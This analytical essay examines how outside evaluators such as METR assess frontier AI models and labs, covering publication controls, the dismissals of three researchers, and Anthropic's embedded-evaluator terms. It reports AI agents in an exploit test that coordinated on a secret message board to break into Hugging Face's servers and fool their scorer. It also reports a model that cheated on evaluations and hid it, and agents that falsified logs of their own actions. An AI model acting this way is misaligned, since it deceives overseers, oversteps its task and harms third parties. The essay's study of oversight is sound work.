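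In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. One extract defines confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. Evaluators need written approval before publishing, and another extract makes the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy review can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute interpretations it dislikes before anyone else has read them.

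### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI provided much more for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, which lacked the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents involving the model and updated its answers to a questionnaire about its risk management.

The evaluation still didn't produce a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted it as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It nevertheless judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark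 scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was for confidentiality, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could freely publish anything that relied only on information that had become public. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

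A right to block conclusions can mislead the public even if the company seldom uses it. If three of ten evaluations find something alarming and the company blocks two of those three, the public sees eight reports, only one of them alarming. The rate appears to be one in eight when it is three in ten. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this to METR, and METR could damage the company's reputation by refusing to work with it again. But readers have to rely on the two organisations' good faith, and an audit should make that unnecessary.

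### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered more than a single model launch. For an exercise that ran from February to March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. OpenAI's questionnaire for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was an updated version of the one used for this report. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had said it aimed to assess the near-term risk, across the whole industry, that people could lose control of the most advanced AI systems.

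| | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | February to March 2026 | Not stated |
| Model versions | Earlier checkpoints | Internal models from four developers | Final version and one without safeguards |
| Internal information | Some of OpenAI's test results | Non-public information from four developers | Raw chain of thought, incidents, answers to a questionnaire |
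| Payment to METR | None, apart from access and tokens | None, apart from access and tokens | None, apart from access and tokens |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to approve results from before release | Not compared | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |

OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, whatever they find, and says that some decline. It counts free use of its models as payment. METR says that it accepts no compensation but does take access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. It says it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR doesn't earn fees that a developer could withdraw, but it has an interest in keeping its access.

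OpenAI showed METR far more in 2026 than in 2023, but its control over METR's work changed much less. Of the items on Apollo Research's list, METR had the raw chain of thought and a version with fewer safeguards, though OpenAI's provisions for GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention fine-tuning or activations. OpenAI decided what METR could examine, its release schedule limited METR's time, and it could veto parts of the text. By contrast, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to its own staff's that October, and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

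### What testing before release misses

An evaluation just before release is useful if the main danger comes from customers, but a model can do harm before it has any customers. Employees sometimes use a new model for months before its release, thieves could steal the weights, and a model under test can attack systems outside the test, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic didn't intend to release Mythos Preview to the public, so a rule requiring tests only before public release might never have applied to it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, and repeated the point in its o3 report.

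A test of the finished model also reveals little about how it came to behave as it does. Suppose a developer notices a model lying in January, trains it until the lies stop, and gives it to outside testers in March. The training may have made the model honest or taught it to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. In either case, it could give the same answers in March. To tell which happened, testers would want to see the January version, the training data and the records of what changed.

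This problem affects METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had noticed undesirable behaviour, including cheating and attempts to conceal it, but was partly reassured that the behaviour was so visible. OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents, and it hadn't trained the model's chain of thought to look better, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model behaved much better, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model had improved or was just hiding its behaviour would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which testing before release doesn't provide.

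METR had begun to get some of that access by the spring of 2026. In March, it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of Anthropic's internal risk reports. This work examined how Anthropic controlled its models while using them, so it didn't depend on a launch date.

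### Why developers work with evaluators at all

OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it against blind spots and against simply confirming what it already believes. The gpt-oss review supports this, because OpenAI changed its experiments in response to the reviewers' recommendations. Casper and colleagues add that access to a model's internals helps testers explain why a problem occurs, which makes it easier to fix.

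OpenAI also says openly that it wants to build trust. A respected non-profit's name on a system card may impress people who never read the terms of its work. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes the public or regulators trust a system they should examine more closely. METR has tried to prevent this by stating plainly what its evaluations can't establish, but a developer doesn't have to repeat those caveats as prominently as the endorsement.

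Developers also restrict access to prevent leaks, embarrassment and lawsuits. The worry about security is real, as METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can work on the developer's premises or over a restricted connection, and they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site. Such measures would reduce the risk of theft, but a bad report would still embarrass the company.

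Some developers may just doubt that outside evaluators are worth the trouble. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a forum post, reports that an employee of a leading developer said external evaluators were very slow and the company was far better at drawing out a model's abilities. The remark is second-hand and anonymous but plausible, since the company's staff know the model and have had it for longer. Developers are partly responsible for this gap, though, because evaluators who get two weeks, an early checkpoint and a selection of internal results will usually find less than the people who built the model.

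## The Hugging Face investigation and the three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages, and hundreds of them went on to break into Hugging Face's servers.

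The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved, and on 5 August it told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

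### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI asked for the outside inquiry and set its limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR under contract. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July and had them back twice in August, for six days in all. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free access to the models, of which the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

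The two sides agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from a list METR had recently published of what such an investigation could cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

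All seven questions were about the models and the test, so the investigators had no mandate to ask what OpenAI's managers knew or decided. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, which makes sense for an account of the attack but not for judging whether the company should have prevented it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

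Within those limits, OpenAI was generous with its records. The investigators received everything the agents had posted on the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chain of thought. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This could have misled them, because the search was less likely to find agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. When the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI searched for any use of the board and gave them 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board.

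OpenAI could have stopped after the first two days if it had only wanted to say it had invited outsiders. It also let the investigators question nine of its researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request whatever else they wanted. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

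### What the outsiders added

OpenAI had already revealed the message board, but the investigators showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early reports had said they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in the collection were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials.

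The investigators' answer to the question OpenAI added partly shifts attention to the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way, and an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat. That is useful to know, but a different model might have given up, so the explanation is incomplete without the excluded question about training.

The investigators' reading of the transcripts was the least reliable part of their work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people couldn't have got through the material in six days without AI, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two collections of transcripts. When an attacking agent submitted malicious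 code under a harmless description, the agent writing up the incident failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but they couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. Mother Jones reported Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the attackers had altered the message board, since agents had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's systems before the company copied the board. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. In a follow-up letter, Casar asked what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took, which the inquiry hadn't covered.

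OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators marked these cuts and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

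They also admitted that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting and editing it. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators may soften their wording without being asked when a company can refuse the next investigation.

### How the three researchers lost their jobs

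Five weeks after the reports, OpenAI fired three of its employees who had worked on these problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident and was a founding member of Apollo Research. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had coined the term "pacing".

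The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

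| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. |
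| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. |

All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described, and denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, adds that, according to OpenAI, all three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings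 with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

### What the public evidence supports

Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the findings of its investigation, and the company hasn't described any information that it believes any of the three passed on. Korbak calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice. They also make the dispute harder to resolve, because OpenAI can't recover the messages and the researchers can't produce them to show they were harmless.

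We can infer little about OpenAI's motive from the fact that suspicion fell on these three researchers. The timing fits OpenAI's account, since the dismissals came at the end of a leak inquiry, but all three had also been pressing the company on safety, which seems to support the researchers' account. The leak, however, concerned the same issue that Korbak and Balesni had been campaigning about. In August Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Both an honest investigator looking for the source and a manager looking for an excuse to get rid of critics would probably have started with employees who opposed such designs and talked to outsiders.

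OpenAI's silence is hard to interpret too. Employers often keep personnel matters private, sometimes for legal reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him exactly what he had done. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this made OpenAI look worse. The company may have learned to say less, whether or not it had good reasons for the dismissals. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record.

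Carelessness could also explain the dismissals. Balesni later wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with a break-in by its own agents and then a leak about its most important model, so it could plausibly have made hasty judgements.

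Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. This was his one prediction that outsiders could check. In November OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start, among four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. This is evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted to shut out evaluators altogether, but it doesn't show whether the company wanted to get rid of three critics.

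*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty House Democrats, including Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They wanted answers by 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. Until it gives some detail, there is no good reason to treat either account as established.

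### Why investigators depend on insiders

Outside investigators who have to request records need to know which records exist, and they learn much of this from employees. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been building improvised message boards since at least May. Another mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's orders. This would have been hard to learn from a week of transcripts. The investigators couldn't pursue it because the effects of training were out of scope, but anyone who reopens the case now knows to ask about it.

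A more troubling example comes from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times in saying that two employees warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to Casar in August. Constantin reports that, on the day of the letter, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. If that is right, the monitoring gap the two employees described may have mattered most. An investigator could have read every message the agents wrote without learning that anyone had warned the company.

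Fear can therefore weaken an investigation even if the investigators' formal access stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 200 collections of records, one of which contains evidence of a serious problem, and that evaluators have time to examine ten. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it. If five employees know where it is and each has a 50% chance of telling the evaluators, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If a dismissal frightens the employees and lowers each one's chance of speaking to 10%, that falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Including the 5% chance of finding the evidence at random, the evaluators' overall chance of success drops from about 97% to 44%. This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, which overstates the chance that someone speaks up, since people tend to watch what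 their colleagues do.

There is some evidence of such fear at OpenAI, though it comes from people with a grievance. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". METR declined to comment on the dismissals. In OpenAI's defense, hundreds of its employees signed the petition for pacing, and it had tolerated public criticism from Korbak for some time. But employees who see him lose his job, and don't learn why, may reasonably decide that criticism is no longer safe.

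Unclear rules make this worse, because people who don't know where the limit is will stay well away from it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety committees that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but this commits the company to little until the rules exist. Mother Jones has since reported that OpenAI chooses which employees some of its new evaluators can interview, which leaves the company some control over these conversations.

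### The risk of leaks

OpenAI has reason to worry about leaks. The Information's story about Astra concerned the design of OpenAI's most advanced model. Such details are easier to steal than a model's weights, which are stored in an enormous file, because an employee can pass on the main idea behind a design in a short conversation. A few weeks before the dismissals became news, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. AI companies also fear that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

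Physical precautions can deal with part of this. In a separate exercise that summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI had both accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Such precautions make it hard to take documents away, but people can still remember what a colleague told them, so companies also want rules about conversations.

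A trade secret can also be a safety problem, because whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on the model's design. Hindustan Times reports that in October Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. That rule is much clearer than anything OpenAI has published, but it would still stop an employee from explaining to METR how a new design hides the model's reasoning.

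An approved channel that keeps a record would help both sides. If Korbak and Greenblatt had discussed everything on such a channel, OpenAI could point to the messages it objected to, or the researchers could show that they had said nothing wrong. But employees who want to report that their own managers ignored a warning won't write it where those managers can read it, so they also need a channel that the company doesn't control.

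### Who protects an employee who speaks up

OpenAI's staff have asked for such a route before. In June 2024, current and former employees called on AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, the Press Herald (2024) reported. Staff reportedly had no confidential way to give information to the investigation that preceded Altman's return to the board in March 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

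The most relevant protection is in SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem.

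An outside evaluator like METR isn't on that list, so an employee who tells METR that a new model can't be monitored may not have the legal protection that telling the attorney general might provide, even if the company invited METR in. Korbak and Balesni also raised their concerns inside OpenAI, and the law might protect them for that if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. They would still have to show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI could respond that it fired them for mishandling information. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire people for sharing safety information.

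## Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators and the dispute over who publishes

On 12 September 2026, seventeen days after the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for every frontier developer to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to do so even if its rivals didn't. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He thought such access was the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

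The essay also set out practical terms, summarised in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Evaluators would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and about the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The company already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as support for her own argument that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

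Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Anthropic later conceded that the parallel isn't perfect. A bank supervisor works for a regulator, which can keep much of what it learns confidential because it can order the bank to change. An evaluator at Anthropic has no such authority and relies mainly on telling the public what it found, so a company that controls what the evaluator can publish also controls most of its influence.

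Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, Outlook India reported in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, explains that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had kept to the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also test OpenAI's safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means a limited view of a model's internals.

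These principles were more cautious than Altman's pledge. Assessors would control their findings, but they would agree on scope and access with OpenAI before starting. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, agreeing on the scope in advance kept the outsiders from asking what OpenAI's managers had known. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of what Altman promised.

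### Accenture as the first choice

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator within a week of the essay. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

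Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that they run a joint business group under a December 2025 deal. A harsh report about Claude could therefore hurt business that Accenture shares with Anthropic.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Its minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers don't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator's pay doesn't depend on what it finds. The signatories also asked for evaluators to have broad access and protection from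 retaliation. By mid-October, the letter had more than 200 signatures.

Accenture seems to meet the condition on ownership. Anthropic can pay Faculty directly without breaking the condition on pay, provided the fee is the same whatever Faculty concludes, although Faculty might still worry about whether Anthropic will renew the contract. Accenture fails the condition on other business unless the joint business group is very small. But it earns most of its money elsewhere and could survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small non-profit that specialises in frontier models might struggle without access to the companies that build them.

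Anthropic said in its announcement that the work was too urgent to wait for a better funding system, and that in the long run the money should come from governments or a pooled fund. The deal was not exclusive. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic was already talking to non-profits, including METR, about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves. METR could afford this, since it had announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A pooled fund would remove the problem of direct payment, but Accenture would still have other business with Anthropic.

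Self-funding doesn't settle every doubt about an evaluator's independence either. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, doubts that METR is independent, since it has connections to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. In a field this small, nearly everyone qualified to evaluate a frontier developer knows people who work at one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

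In October Anthropic published its own requirements for evaluators, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test is going wrong (for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned), access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. They must also be independent, with no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. An evaluator that Anthropic pays and runs a joint business group with seems unlikely to fully meet the independence requirement.

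### The October negotiations

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over publication than their September statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks, cited in The Indian Express, said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October and were worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One person said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

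Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions. It said it had told its previous evaluators that they controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But with new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

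Reuters relied on anonymous sources, who may have had a side in the negotiation. But neither company fully contradicted them in its reply. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still have considerable power over individual passages. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind developers already use with evaluators, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

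One innocent explanation is that company lawyers usually start with the strictest terms and then give way. Amodei's essay could have committed Anthropic to a principle before anyone had drafted a contract. But a company worried only about its trade secrets would be satisfied with the power to remove them. Editorial control over a whole report also covers its emphasis and conclusions, so asking for it suggests that somebody was also worried about the company's image, or at least hadn't tried to separate that concern from protecting trade secrets.

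A new evaluator may well misunderstand how a company works, but requiring the company's approval to publish is a poor way to deal with that. The right to comment is enough, because Anthropic could point out a misread test result before publication and publish a correction if Faculty ignored it. The right to approve adds something only when the evaluator has heard the objection and still thinks its findings are right.

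Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer that can end the arrangement may never need to use its formal powers over the text, because the evaluators will already be careful about what they write. METR and Redwood had said something similar about their own report on the Hugging Face incident.

### The terms METR got

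Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team of six had started work. The terms were close to those in Amodei's essay. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand, and METR may publicly say whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover.

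This was a large change from earlier practice. METR had assessed Claude Opus 5.5 shortly before, without pay, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-level access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the lowest tier. It had already published a pilot review of one risk report and was examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next one. Anthropic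 said it would then consider giving SecureBio more freedom. Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic had announced, was still at an early stage.

The tiers help explain how Anthropic could promise publication without editorial control and still negotiate for approval. An outsider who hears that an "independent evaluator" has reviewed Claude needs to know which tier the evaluator was in. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR promised that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

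In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require embedded evaluators. Until it does, METR's rights depend on an agreement with the company it is examining.

### Who needs to be kept from knowing

The companies have several reasons for secrecy, which are often lumped together as "security". But a reason to keep a fact from the public may not justify keeping it from six evaluators under contract, since showing it to them is very different from publishing it.

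| Reason for secrecy | Withhold from the evaluator? | Withhold from the public? | Narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Copies of the weights, but not tests on them | The weights and details of their protection | On-site devices, staff vetting, access that expires |
| Dangerous findings | Only from staff who don't need them | The instructions, but not the conclusion | Delayed publication, summaries |
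| Trade secrets reaching rivals | Rarely | The method, but not its effect on risk | Cooling-off periods, disclosed redactions |
| A pending share offering | No | Briefly at most | A ban on trading, simultaneous publication |
| Embarrassment | No | No | A right of reply |

The fullest public treatment of the security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. It lists seven risks, any of which could help somebody turn the model into a weapon: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should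 have ended.

They then set these risks against six types of access, which range from sending prompts to examining a model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on, and give each combination an indicative severity rating. Rating each combination is a better way to decide on access than asking whether outsiders are a security risk in general, because an evaluator who reads incident reports on a company laptop poses a very different threat from one who can copy files off a training cluster. They propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each.

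Hurel and colleagues complain that developers restrict access because nobody has mapped the risks properly, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do their job. They don't argue for keeping evaluators out, even though Google, a frontier developer with secrets to protect, supported the project.

One of their principles, "least privilege", fits embedded evaluation badly. It means giving each person only the access a task requires, which works well for running a known test. But an embedded evaluator is partly there to discover problems nobody has thought to ask about, so it isn't possible to list in advance which records the evaluator will need. A reasonable compromise would be broad access to documents and people, with tight limits on the few things that would be disastrous to lose.

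### Theft and dangerous findings

The weights are the clearest example of something that would be disastrous to leak, since redaction can't help once somebody has copied them. This justifies stopping evaluators from taking a copy, but they rarely need one. They can run tests and examine the model's internals on devices that stay in the building, like those OpenAI issued for the pilot review of its monitoring.

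Six more people also add little to the risk a company already faces from its own staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 employees have access to internal systems and each is equally likely to steal something or lose a password. Adding six equally risky evaluators raises the total risk by 0.2%. If each evaluator were ten times as risky as an employee, the increase would still be 2%. An evaluator whose organisation has weak security could be riskier still, and attackers stole a key from METR this year. But Anthropic can reduce this risk by issuing its own computers, vetting the evaluators and cutting off their access when the work ends. The risk of stolen weights doesn't justify controlling reports, since a report doesn't contain the weights.

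Dangerous findings are different, because publishing them is what makes them dangerous. If SecureBio found that Claude would help with a particular step in making a pathogen, it should not publish the prompts and answers. It could still report that the model gave a novice substantial help, how confident it is in that finding, and whether Anthropic's safeguards blocked such help in practice. Anthropic should not keep the finding from the evaluators, since they are there to look for it. It can limit the details to those with the right expertise and vetting. A METR researcher who studies deception, for example, does not need them.

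A delay is enough for flaws that the company can repair. Computer security researchers commonly tell a company about a vulnerability and publish after the company has had time to fix it. OpenAI's principles apply the same idea to outside assessments. But the delay needs a deadline. Without one, a company could keep a report unpublished by never finishing the repair, and readers might learn about a flaw in a model only after the model had been replaced.

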